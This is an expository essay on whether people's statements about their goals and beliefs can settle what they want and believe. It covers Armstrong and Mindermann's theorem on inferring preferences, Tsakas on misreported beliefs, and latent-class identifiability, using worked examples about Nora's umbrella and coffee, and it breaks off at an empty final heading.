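# Whether What People Say About Their Goals and Beliefs Settles What They Want and Believe

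## The problem: one action, many possible motives, and a person who can be asked

People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires. For example, someone goes to the fridge because she wants milk and thinks there is some in it. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes it as widely accepted that they are central to how people explain and predict each other's behaviour. Observers can't see these states directly, so they infer them from what people do and say. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have all asked whether people's statements about their own minds can settle what they believe and want, or whether those statements are more behaviour to be explained.

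Nora leaves her flat one morning with an umbrella. The obvious explanation is that she expects rain and hates getting wet, but she might instead expect a hot, cloudless day and want shade. Either pair of belief and desire would explain the umbrella, and someone watching from across the street couldn't tell which pair she has. The belief from one pair doesn't work with the desire from the other, since someone who expects sun and minds only getting wet has no reason to carry an umbrella.

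The same belief can also lead to different actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes it is going to rain and leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. In the 1950s, philosophers including Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised this kind of difficulty against logical behaviourism, the doctrine that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how they are disposed to behave. They objected that a belief leads to particular behaviour only in combination with other mental states.

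But a neighbour can ask Nora why she has an umbrella. She says, "It's going to rain, and I hate getting wet." Nearly everyone would take that to settle the question. A belief and a desire together led her to bring the umbrella, and her answer states each separately.

### What the answer adds

A latent agent model is a hypothesis that explains someone's behaviour by their beliefs, desires and way of deciding, none of which is directly observed. In one such model, Nora expects rain and hates getting wet. In another, she expects sun and wants shade. Both models assume that she decides sensibly. In a third, she expects sun, doesn't care about shade, and grabs whatever hangs by the door.

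Underdetermination occurs when several latent agent models fit all the available data equally well. It depends on the data, so more observation sometimes helps. Suppose the observer follows Nora and sees her open the umbrella in bright sun. That is good evidence that she likes shade, but it doesn't show what she expected when she left home.

An unknown is identified when the data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it, and partially identified when they rule out some values but leave several. If the forecast was for rain, and the observer assumes that Nora read it, believed it and decides sensibly, then her umbrella is evidence about her desires alone. Economists have often made similar assumptions. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, describes the prevailing practice as assuming that people's expectations are objectively correct, which leaves only their preferences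 to infer. Manski thinks this has hurt the field's credibility, because researchers have great difficulty defending the assumption.

Even the most ordinary inference from choice to preference requires an assumption that choices alone cannot justify. Köszegi and Rabin (2008) illustrate this with an absurd case in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*. If a person always picks cake over painful death, her choices are still consistent with her being happiest if someone imposed death on her without offering a choice. Nobody believes this of anyone, but the reason is common sense about people, since no record of choices could refute it.

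A self-report is a person's spoken or written statement about their own goals, beliefs, intentions or reasons. To learn anything from one, a listener needs a reporting model, which is an assumption about how a person's mental state and situation determine what they say. Nora's neighbour, for example, implicitly assumes that people mostly answer idle questions about the weather truthfully.

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this. Say the neighbour starts out thinking the rain model and the shade model equally likely. The umbrella does not move him, since both models predict it. Then Nora says "rain". By Bayes' rule his new odds are his old odds multiplied by

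P(she says "rain" | rain model) / P(she says "rain" | shade model).

If he thinks she would say "rain" 95 times in 100 when she expects rain and 5 times in 100 when she expects sun, the ratio is 19, and he should now consider the rain model 19 times as likely as the other. But suppose Nora has a skin condition she would rather not discuss, and would say "rain" whatever she expected. A neighbour who knew this would put the ratio at 1, and the same answer would leave his odds unchanged.

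### Predicting, narrowing, settling

People arguing about self-reports often treat three questions as one: whether reports help predict what people will do, whether they narrow the set of agent models that fit the evidence, and whether they narrow it to exactly one.

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. Suppose Nora says, "I'll have my umbrella with me tomorrow." This may be an excellent guide to what she will do, but it doesn't show whether she wants the umbrella for rain or for shade. If she says, "It's going to rain," a listener who trusts her can conclude that it's for rain. Yet many models of her goals and beliefs would still fit. She may hate getting wet, want to protect a borrowed jacket, or hope to share the umbrella with someone at the bus stop. To narrow these to a single model, the neighbour would have to ask a good deal more and trust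 every answer.

An observer could predict everything a person does and still not know the person's goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that any goals are compatible with complete knowledge of how a person will act, so further observation cannot settle what the person wants.

There are two reasons to want more than good predictions of what someone will do. One is that helping people requires knowing what they want. A friend choosing between a raincoat and a sun hat as a present for Nora can't decide from even a perfect record of when she carries an umbrella. The other is that a wrong model can fit everything observed so far and then fail in a new setting. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. An observer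 who concludes that Sam likes wasabi can explain the spoonful but will probably be wrong about the next meal.

### Four kinds of report

People report their current goals ("I want to stay dry"), their current beliefs, their future intentions, and their reasons for what they have already done. These reports differ in what a listener could check them against.

People seldom begin a report of belief with "I believe". When Nora says "It's going to rain", she is talking about the weather, but the neighbour also learns what she thinks. Whether it rains doesn't show whether she believed it would. If the afternoon stays dry, she was wrong about the weather, but she may still have expected rain.

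Later behaviour seems to check a report of intention, but a mismatch between them can have several explanations. If Nora says she will walk home tonight and then takes the bus, she may have misstated her intention, changed her mind, or misjudged herself. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a diner who bets, when hungry, that she will later choose a full main course, and bets on an appetizer when she has just eaten. Her actual choice depends only on how hungry she is when she chooses. Her forecast can be sincere and still wrong, because she underestimates how much a change in her hunger will change what she wants.

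"I took it because of the forecast" is the hardest claim for the speaker to get right, since it is about what caused her to act. She can be wrong about that and right about everything else. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) argues that people who give ill-grounded explanations of their choices typically know what they chose and what their attitudes are, but lack information about how those choices and attitudes came about. So the fact that people are often wrong about their reasons is weak evidence that they are often wrong about their goals or beliefs.

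### Four ways a report can mislead

Lying is the familiar one. Nora expects sun, wants shade, and says "rain" to keep her skin condition to herself.

Strategic speech is speech chosen for its effect on the listener, whether or not it is true. If Nora dreads the office picnic, she may mention the chance of rain to everyone she meets in the lift. She may also believe what she says. A colleague who concludes that she worries a lot about the weather is wrong, even though her statement was true, because he has misunderstood why she made it.

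*Normative assumptions*, a post about how machines might learn human values, objects to simply asking people what they value, because they "sometimes lie or mislead or tell less than the full truth". The post then considers giving a learning system a database of statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths, so that it could learn to filter out such answers. But the labels are also human statements, so anyone who doubts the original answers has the same grounds for doubting the labels.

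Confabulation is giving a reason or description that is not the true one while sincerely believing it. Suppose Nora took the umbrella only because it hung in front of her as she reached for her keys. When asked why, she cites the forecast, a sensible reason that played no part in her action, and she believes what she says. According to Bortolotti, someone who reports what she knows to be untrue or ill-grounded is deceiving, whereas a confabulator believes her own story. Because Nora is sincere, a listener can't detect her mistake by looking for insincerity.

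Finally, a speaker may use words in a sense the listener does not expect. If Nora says "It's going to be nasty out," most people will think she means wet, but if she sunburns in twenty minutes, she may mean cloudless. The listener's question can also be ambiguous. "Why did you take it?" can be understood as a request for the cause of the choice or for a justification. Bortolotti notes that a person who hears it the second way will offer a good reason for the choice, whether or not that reason motivated it.

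Technical vocabulary makes this worse. Beck describes an economist who, at work, uses "she prefers red wine to white" only to summarize a pattern of choices, but who means something about her own mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red. Manski explains in a footnote that "preferences" in his article means preferences over outcomes, whereas decision theorists often mean preferences over actions. In Nora's case, the rain-hater and the shade-seeker have the same preference over actions, since both would rather take the umbrella than leave it, but different preferences over outcomes, since one wants to be dry and the other wants to be cool.

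### Two positions, and who needs an answer

One position is that language gives access to the mind that action does not. Falvey (2000), in *The Basis of First-Person Authority*, starts with the example of a colleague who found out what Falvey thought of a student's dissertation by asking him. On this account, asking is the best and simplest way to find out what another person thinks, wants or feels. Normally the speaker just informs the listener, who does not treat the answer as evidence in the way he might treat a friend's constant disparaging remarks about herself as evidence that she is depressed.

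Falvey also argues that someone who sincerely says "I believe it will rain" is expressing the very belief that the sentence ascribes to her, so what she says about herself is true. Sincerity does not guarantee the truth of most assertions, since a person can sincerely say that the library is two blocks away and be wrong. Falvey concludes that a listener is warranted in accepting what others say they believe unless there is reason to suspect insincerity, and allows that lying and self-deception set limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* lists a presumption of truth for such statements among the features that may make self-knowledge special. Winokur (2022), in *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning*, quotes the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's practical observation that people cannot pursue a shared goal efficiently unless they can tell each other what they believe,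 want and intend.

The opposing view is that speech is one more action. Nora says "rain" because of what she believes and wants, including what she believes about her neighbour and wants from him. The argument from Gene applies to her sentence as much as to her umbrella, because a belief in rain does not by itself make anyone say so. She must also want to tell him, or want something that telling him will bring about. A listener therefore has the same problem as the observer across the street, with some extra unknowns. In the most radical version of the problem, the interpreter doesn't know the language either, and has to work out what the speaker's words mean and what she believes and wants all at once.

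Common experience seems to count against this. *Is my result wrong?*, a post that takes up the objection to proofs like Armstrong and Mindermann's, points out that people estimate each other's wants from behaviour all the time, and that the others often agree with the estimate. But agreeing is also something people say, so someone who holds that speech is one more action will want to know why agreement should be treated differently from other actions.

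Both sides can accept that asking people is useful. Falvey's rule makes an exception for suspected insincerity, so anyone using the rule must judge when the exception applies. Those who treat speech as action have to explain how people learn so much from talking to each other.

Economists disagree about what data to collect. One version of revealed preference theory, as Beck describes it, accepts only choices as evidence, which excludes verbal reports. Manski holds that choices made under uncertainty are consistent with too many combinations of preferences and expectations, and wants economists to ask people for their subjective probabilities. Among philosophers of mind, functionalists define a mental state by its causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. Speech is part of that behaviour, but whether it deserves more weight than the rest is a separate question.

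People who build AI systems use both kinds of evidence. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers who try to learn human preferences from behaviour often adopt the economists' revealed-preference tradition without much question. Other methods start from what people express when asked. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model according to people's judgements of its outputs. Such a judgement is partly a choice and partly a statement. *Normative assumptions* calls everything people train an AI on "essentially human answers of some sort". Systems that learn from written text depend on such answers most heavily, because they usually get a sentence like Nora's without the street or the weather, and they cannot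 ask the writer what she meant.

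## Proofs that speech, counted as one more action, leaves the ambiguity in place

Armstrong and Mindermann give a precise version of the view that speech is one more action. They wrote about machines that infer people's goals from behaviour, but they define behaviour broadly enough to include talking, so if their theorem holds for everything a person does, it also covers what she says.

### The theorem

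The model consists of a person, a list of possible states of the world, and a finite list of actions she can take. Her policy, π, gives the action she takes in each state. Her reward function, R, represents her goals by giving each action in each state a number from −1 to 1. Her planner, p, is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. An ideally rational person's planner would return the best policy for any reward function, but a real person's planner includes her biases and oversights, so it often returns a worse one. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy when p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those goals who made decisions that way would act exactly as this person does.

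Beliefs have no separate symbol in this model. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs with forgetfulness and limited planning as limits on how well people pursue their goals, so a false belief is part of the planner, p. In an example from their appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. She can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In either case, R represents what she wants, while the way she estimates Bob's hand is part of p.

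The observer in the theorem knows more than any real observer could. He knows Alice's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so he has nothing left to learn by watching her. Theorem 1 is about what he can conclude:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour rules out no goals. Her behaviour, written as a policy π, could come from a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so any reward function is compatible with what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial.

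Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every number in R, for instance, is harmless because it keeps the person's preferences in the same order. Some other ambiguities disappear if the researcher can watch an ideally rational person in enough different environments. But the ambiguity in Theorem 1 can remain no matter how many environments the researcher observes, because the person may be irrational in all of them.

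Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about learning from corrupted rewards. It implies that if a helper cannot rule out any goals the person might have, then whatever the helper does, the loss measured by some of those goals will be at least half the largest possible loss.

### Nora says she wants coffee

There are only finitely many sentences below any given length, so the list of actions can include them all. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a state can include the whole history, including any questions someone has just asked. A person's policy then includes every answer she would give to every question, and the theorem applies to it unchanged.

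Suppose Nora's policy has just two lines. At a counter with coffee and tea, she takes coffee. When a colleague asks what she wants, she says "I want coffee" rather than "I want tea". Each of these pairs predicts both actions:

| Pair | Her goals | How she decides | Is "I want coffee" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, (p, R) | Taking coffee and saying "I want coffee" score 1. Taking tea and saying "I want tea" score 0. | She picks the action with the highest score. | Yes |
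| Indifferent, (p_π, 0) | Everything scores 0. | She takes coffee and says "I want coffee" whatever the scores are. | No, she wants nothing |
| Inverted, (−p, −R) | Taking coffee and saying "I want coffee" score −1. Taking tea and saying "I want tea" score 0. | She picks the action with the lowest score. | No, she wants tea |

In the sensible pair, saying "I want coffee" scores 1 because Nora likes to answer truthfully. The indifferent pair combines the planner from the proof of Theorem 1 with a reward function that is zero everywhere. In the inverted pair, Nora wants tea and wants to say so, but both times she does the opposite of what she wants.

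An inverted pair always exists. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so that −p treats any goals the way p would treat their opposites. Giving −p the reversed goals therefore produces

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The two minus signs cancel. Whichever pair describes Nora correctly, another pair with exactly opposite goals predicts the same behaviour.

Suppose the colleague then asks, "Are you sure you don't secretly want tea?" and Nora says she's sure. Her answer adds a line to her policy that all three pairs can accommodate. The indifferent planner now includes the new answer, and in the inverted pair Nora gives it because it scores lowest. As with the umbrella, every pair predicts the answer with certainty, so hearing it leaves the odds unchanged.

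A real colleague would dismiss the indifferent and inverted pairs because they make Nora's answer false. In doing so, he would rely on a reporting model in which she tells the truth, which is an assumption about her planner. That assumption may be excellent, but he can't have got it from her answer, because all three pairs predict that answer.

Armstrong's post *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* also makes a more practical case against relying on questions. Alice's motives may stay hidden "even under questioning", he argues, because people have strong reasons to mislead others about whom they are attracted to and how they play poker. She might also be honest, or try a double bluff. This argument is weaker than the theorem because it depends on Alice having something to hide, whereas the inverted Nora has no wish to deceive anyone.

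Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, in practice, people could find out whether Alice wanted love or money by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she knew Bob's cards. They add that anyone who interprets her behaviour this way already makes many normative assumptions. If Alice folds a hand she knows would win, most people will conclude that she wanted to lose, because they assume she isn't acting against her own wishes.

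### Why simpler explanations are not enough

Preferring simple hypotheses would not rule out every absurd pair, even if the inverted Nora seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. They measure this using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

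One is the indifferent pair. Another is the greedy pair, whose planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward and whose reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. On this account, people always want to do what they are doing, so if Nora leaves her umbrella on the bus, she wanted to leave it there. In the two-line coffee example, the greedy pair is identical to the sensible pair because Nora makes no mistakes. The anti-greedy pair's planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives -1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so Nora always does what she least wants to do.

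No compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, because applying the pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy and takes only a few extra instructions. Adding a few instructions to that program gives each of the three absurd pairs, so they must all be close to the minimum length.

The same reasoning shows that a sensible pair and its inverted twin have similar lengths, since turning one into the other takes only two minus signs. Engineers often make a similar switch when they describe a system as minimizing a cost instead of maximizing a reward, and the calculations come out the same. The calculations don't show whether a high number is good or bad for the person.

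Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and find that versions of the absurd pairs still do well. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three absurd pairs, but someone could get around this by dividing all situations into two groups and using the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other.

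This part of the argument is less secure than Theorem 1. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can do things such as reverse a sign or find the highest number, but how short these programs must be is a matter of judgement. Small differences in length can also matter. If an observer halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, a pair that is ten bits shorter than its rival starts out about a thousand times as likely.

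They also don't prove that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, but they conjecture that it is and give informal arguments. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to include such details, while the greedy pair can leave them out because it treats nothing as a bias. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the point more briefly, claiming that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her full policy. A commenter replied that behaviour also contains a lot of information unrelated to beliefs or preferences.

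These arguments work only if the sensible pair is more complex than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Showing that the pair is complex isn't enough, because human behaviour is complex too. If the shortest program works through Nora's actual goals and biases, the sensible pair could be the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt this, including the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple method for working out people's goals from their behaviour, but they don't rule it out.

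### Asking people how rational they are

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer cannot get the missing assumption simply by asking Nora which of her actions were mistakes and using her answers to choose a planner, because people's judgements about rationality vary too much. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. The order of questions can also change what people say about their own values. Someone's assessment of her own rationality therefore depends partly on her history and on how the question is put.

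This evidence about people is separate from the theorem. Variation alone doesn't make self-assessments useless. An observer could ask Nora on many occasions and look for what stays the same in her answers, but he would have to assume that the stable part is accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people have persistent blind spots about their own biases, and a persistent blind spot would produce the same wrong answer every time. Even if all her answers were consistent, they would still be part of her policy, and the theorem would still apply.

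### A rational person with the same problem

The most natural complaint about the theorem is that it allows any planner, including ones that nobody would take seriously as a description of a human being. But economists have long known of a similar ambiguity that arises even for a person who is perfectly rational in their sense, always choosing whatever has the highest expected utility.

Suppose a voter thinks her party will win an election with probability μ. Utility is state-dependent when the worth of a prize depends on which event happens, so let u₁ be the worth of a prize to her if her party wins and u₀ its worth if her party loses. The expected utility of a bet is

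(1 − μ) × u₀(what the bet pays if her party loses) + μ × u₁(what it pays if her party wins).

Each term multiplies a probability by a worth. If the probability goes up and the worth comes down in proportion, the term stays the same. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, sets out the general formula. For any other belief μ′ between 0 and 1, replace the utilities with

u₀′ = (1 − μ)/(1 − μ′) × u₀ and u₁′ = μ/μ′ × u₁.

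Every bet then has the same expected utility as before, so the voter makes the same choice from every set of bets. Her choices are compatible with any belief about the election, as long as she doesn't consider either result certain.

For example, say the voter thinks the election is a coin toss, with a belief of 0.5, and that a certain cash prize is worth 1 to her whoever wins. To describe her instead as having a belief of 0.8, multiply her utilities by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if her party loses and by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if it wins:

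| | Coin-toss description | Confident description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that her party wins | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Worth of the prize if it wins | 1 | 0.625 |
| Worth of the prize if it loses | 1 | 2.5 |
| Probability × worth if it wins | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability × worth if it loses | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the confident description, she expects to win but would value the money four times as much after a defeat, perhaps as a consolation.

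Researchers might hope to settle the matter by asking her for the probability and paying her for accuracy. They often do this with a scoring rule, which sets her reward according to her answer and what actually happens. One such rule gives her a chance of winning the prize. If she answers r, her chance is 1 − (1 − r)² if her party wins and 1 − r² if it loses. Someone who values the prize equally in both cases does best by reporting her true belief. In the coin-toss description, the expected utility of answering r is

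0.5 × 1 × [1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.5 × 1 × [1 − r²],

which is highest at r = 0.5. In the confident description, it is

0.8 × 0.625 × [1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.2 × 2.5 × [1 − r²].

Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, this is the same expression, and she again answers 0.5. A confident voter would give up some of her chance of the prize in victory for a better chance of it in defeat. Tsakas shows that under any rule of this kind, her reported odds equal her actual odds multiplied by the ratio of the prize's worth in victory to its worth in defeat. The confident voter's reported odds are therefore 4 × 0.25 = 1, or even odds.

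So a paid report is one more choice. Each possible answer corresponds to a bet, and the voter chooses a bet by naming a number. Tsakas describes a belief reported this way as "a single point of traditional choice data". The report has the same ambiguity as the voter's other choices.

Tsakas points out that choices can show that a description like the coin-toss one exists, in which the prize is worth the same in both cases, but not that it is the correct one. This matters when, for example, Democrats and Republicans report very different chances for the same candidate, because they may disagree less than their answers suggest. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, calls it well known that choices can't identify beliefs unless researchers assume that utilities don't depend on the event. The remedies proposed in both papers, which include a test for whether someone has reported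 too high or too low a probability, require data beyond ordinary bets.

Assuming rationality does narrow the possibilities. The formula multiplies utilities by positive numbers, so it never reverses what the voter wants within a given event. If she prefers more money to less when her party wins, she does so under every description, which rules out the inverted pair. The assumption still leaves open what she believes and how much a prize is worth to her after a victory compared with a defeat.

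An unpaid answer might do better at showing which description of the voter is right. If she answered sincerely, she would say 0.5 if the coin-toss description were right and 0.8 if the confident one were. Tsakas's argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers only choices between bets. Theorem 1 does cover unpaid answers, but only because it also allows planners that make people insincere or confused. So whether her answer can settle the question depends on whether the listener has good grounds for assuming she is sincere.

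### Looking inside

Armstrong does not think people's goals are unknowable. The theorem is about policies, and two people can have the same policy but arrive at their actions differently. Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix gives two short programs that Alice might be following when she calls. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Both programs call in this hand, but someone who could read them would naturally say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

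That conclusion depends on the names in the programs, and a quantity labelled "chance of winning" might not be an estimate of that chance. Armstrong discusses this problem in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*. Suppose part of Alice's program produces a higher number when Bob looks confident. This could mean she thinks he has good cards or, if she considers him a skilled bluffer, bad ones. Armstrong suggests watching how the program learns. If the number for a given kind of behaviour goes up whenever Bob turns out to have had a good hand, it is more plausibly an estimate of how good his cards are. Armstrong thinks that when a program is detailed enough and closely connected to the world, only a few interpretations of its parts will make sense.

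Even complete knowledge of the program leaves some interpreting to do. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes between knowing what an agent does, knowing the algorithm that produces its behaviour, and knowing which parts of the algorithm are its beliefs and which are its preferences. In a simple diagram of an agent, someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing how the parts connect. The post proposes adding assumptions about what the labels mean, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. One commenter asked what would happen if no part of the algorithm corresponded to preferences, and preferences were only a way for onlookers to interpret it. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't apply when researchers can inspect the algorithm, but they still need normative assumptions. These may be easier to defend, since they concern how a mind works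 and researchers can check some of them against how its parts behave.

A self-report might seem to offer the same kind of access, with Nora looking inside herself. Armstrong's post *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* considers someone whose valuation of an object shifts when she sees a random number, but who leaves out the number's influence when she predicts her own behaviour. Armstrong suggests that her real goals are the ones she models herself as having, so the number's influence counts as a bias. The case for calling it a bias is stronger if she tries to avoid seeing the number whenever she notices its influence. On this definition, a person who accurately describes her model of herself gives the listener a partial look inside.

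But her description is also something she says, so her policy already includes it. Two people could give the same answers to every question even if one consults her model of herself before speaking and the other repeats phrases she has learned. A listener couldn't tell which is which from their words alone. "I want coffee" counts as an introspective report only if Nora's goals, or her model of them, caused her to say it in the right way, and the listener needs some other reason to think they did.

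Armstrong proposes one possible reason in *Using lying to detect human values*. People who claim values they don't have often hesitate or grimace, much as they do when lying about facts. He suggests this is because people's own values feel like facts to them. Developers could therefore train an AI system to recognize lies about factual matters, where they can check the truth, and then use it on statements about values. He says this requires the normative assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts. A lie detector would miss people who sincerely claim values they lack, and a commenter objected that most of the people he had seen making such false claims believed what they were saying.

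Another difficulty for Armstrong's definition is that people's models of themselves can change. A commenter on *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* imagines a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether the drug gives him what he really wants, although the experience of taking it stays the same. Each of his reports could accurately describe how he sees himself at the time. Someone trying to work out his goals would still have to choose which report to use, and the philosopher may never know whether he has finished changing his mind.

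## What must be assumed about speakers for their reports to decide the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for any planner, but real listeners rule some out. Nora's neighbour has opinions about how people answer questions, which make up his reporting model. If two latent agent models fit everything she has done equally well, her choices leave his odds between them unchanged. By Bayes' rule, a report multiplies those odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, and both probabilities come from his reporting model. Two neighbours who have seen Nora make the same choices and hear her give the same answer can therefore draw opposite conclusions from it if their reporting models differ, even when both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

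### Ten answers from one speaker

Suppose the neighbour starts at even odds between the rain model and the shade model. On ten occasions he asks Nora what the umbrella is for, and each time she says rain. He thinks each answer has a 90% chance of being right, whether or not her other answers are right. Each answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the rain model by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so ten answers raise them to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

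A second neighbour also expects 90% of answers to be right, but he thinks that nine people in ten always tell the truth on this subject and the tenth always says the opposite. For him, the chance of hearing "rain" ten times is 0.9 if the rain model is right, because Nora must then be truthful, and 0.1 if the shade model is right, because she must then be contrary. The ratio is 9, which puts his odds at 9 to 1 for the rain model, but they were already 9 to 1 after her first answer and the other nine didn't change them.

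If we asked a thousand people once each and could somehow check their answers, about 900 would be right in either case. So knowing how often people are right doesn't show which neighbour has the better reporting model.

A third neighbour thinks only one person in a hundred is contrary, but that everyone also slips one time in ten. The table gives the odds in favour of rain after Nora has said "rain" every time.

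| Answers | Independent slips only | 1% contrary, plus slips | 10% contrary, no slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 81 | 45 | 9 |
| 3 | 729 | 87 | 9 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 99 | 9 |

However many times the third neighbour asks, his odds cannot pass 99 to 1, the ratio of straightforward people to contrary ones.

Independent slips are a much smaller problem, even when frequent. If Nora's answers were right only 60% of the time, a hundred of them would typically split 60 to 40, giving odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, in favor of the majority answer. A careless speaker can therefore settle a question that a more accurate one leaves open. Shared error, a mistake that affects all of a speaker's reports in the same way, is what blocks identification.

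Nora's consistency doesn't rule out an error shared by all her answers. The second neighbour expects ten identical answers from anyone, truthful or contrary. If slips were independent, as the first neighbour believes, the chance of ten identical answers would be only about 35%, so Nora's answers are mild evidence that the first neighbour is wrong about how people answer. A shared error needn't be a lie, since a persistent blind spot would have the same effect.

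### Checking words against choices and friends

The obvious remedy is to consult sources unlikely to make the same mistake. Statisticians study this with latent-class models, in which each person belongs to one of several hidden groups and researchers see only some indicators of which one. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) built on a theorem Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s to work out how many indicators are needed to identify such a model's parameters.

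A researcher might survey people carrying umbrellas, some of whom want to stay dry and some of whom want shade. For each person, she records a choice (a raincoat or a sun hat as a free gift), the person's own statement, and a friend's testimony. She doesn't know who belongs to which group, how large the groups are, or how reliable any of the indicators is. But she assumes that the indicators are conditionally independent, meaning that within each group, an error in one makes errors in the others no more or less likely. For two groups and three yes-or-no indicators, Kruskal's condition then requires only that each indicator points to rain at a different rate in the two groups. If this condition holds, the frequencies of the combinations of indicators determine the group sizes and all the error rates, but not which group is which.

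The calculation is short when each indicator is wrong equally often in both groups. Let b be an indicator's accuracy doubled, minus 1, so that b is 1 for an indicator that is always right, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for one that is always wrong. For any two indicators, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their b's. Suppose the researcher finds these rates:

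| Pair | Agree | Disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and statement | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| Statement and friend | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| Choice and friend | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two differences that involve statements, and dividing by the third, leaves

b² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

for statements, so their b is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, statements are right 90% of the time, choices 80% and friends 70%. The researcher has measured the reliability of self-reports without learning for certain what any single person wanted.

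Two indicators would not have been enough. A difference of 0.48 between choices and statements fits accuracies of 80% and 90%, but also 98% and 75%, or 74% and 100%. In the general case, two indicators give three independent frequencies for five unknowns, while three give seven for seven. Having as many frequencies as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, though. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three groups and four yes-or-no indicators that has 15 frequencies for 14 unknowns, but infinitely many solutions. They prove that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no indicators are enough for r groups, where the brackets mean rounding up, except at a vanishingly small share of possible parameter values. This means three indicators are enough for two groups, and five for three or four.

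If Nora's choice, her statement and her friend all point to rain, these error rates multiply the odds by 4 × 9 × 7/3 = 84. If her statement points to rain but the other two point against it, the factor is 9 divided by 4 × 7/3, which is just under 1, so her statement and the other two nearly cancel out.

The records have to be linked person by person, because totals for each indicator don't show whether the indicators agree for each person. Chambers, Masatlioglu and Muniz-Langle (2026), in *Belief Identification in Populations*, show a related problem for beliefs. A suitable set of yes-or-no events is enough to recover one rational person's full beliefs, but anonymous totals of a population's answers for each event may not reveal how beliefs are distributed in it.

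The result depends mostly on conditional independence. Suppose Nora's friend knows only what she has told him about her tastes, and the same is true of everyone else's friend. Statements and friends then agree 100% of the time, choices agree with each of them 74% of the time, and the formula gives b² = 0.48 × 1 / 0.48 = 1. Self-reports appear to be infallible, although a tenth of them are still wrong. The researcher can't easily detect this, because she needs all seven frequencies to estimate the seven unknowns and has none left to test the assumption. A fourth indicator would give her 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, which would allow some checking.

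The mathematics doesn't require the hidden groups to differ in what they want, either. If people think it vain to carry an umbrella for shade, some who want shade may say "rain", take the raincoat in public and tell their friends the same. The calculation would then sort people by the motive they present to others. The researcher also has to know how many groups there are. Allman and colleagues say that knowing this number is crucial to their approach, and they don't try to estimate it.

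### Naming the groups

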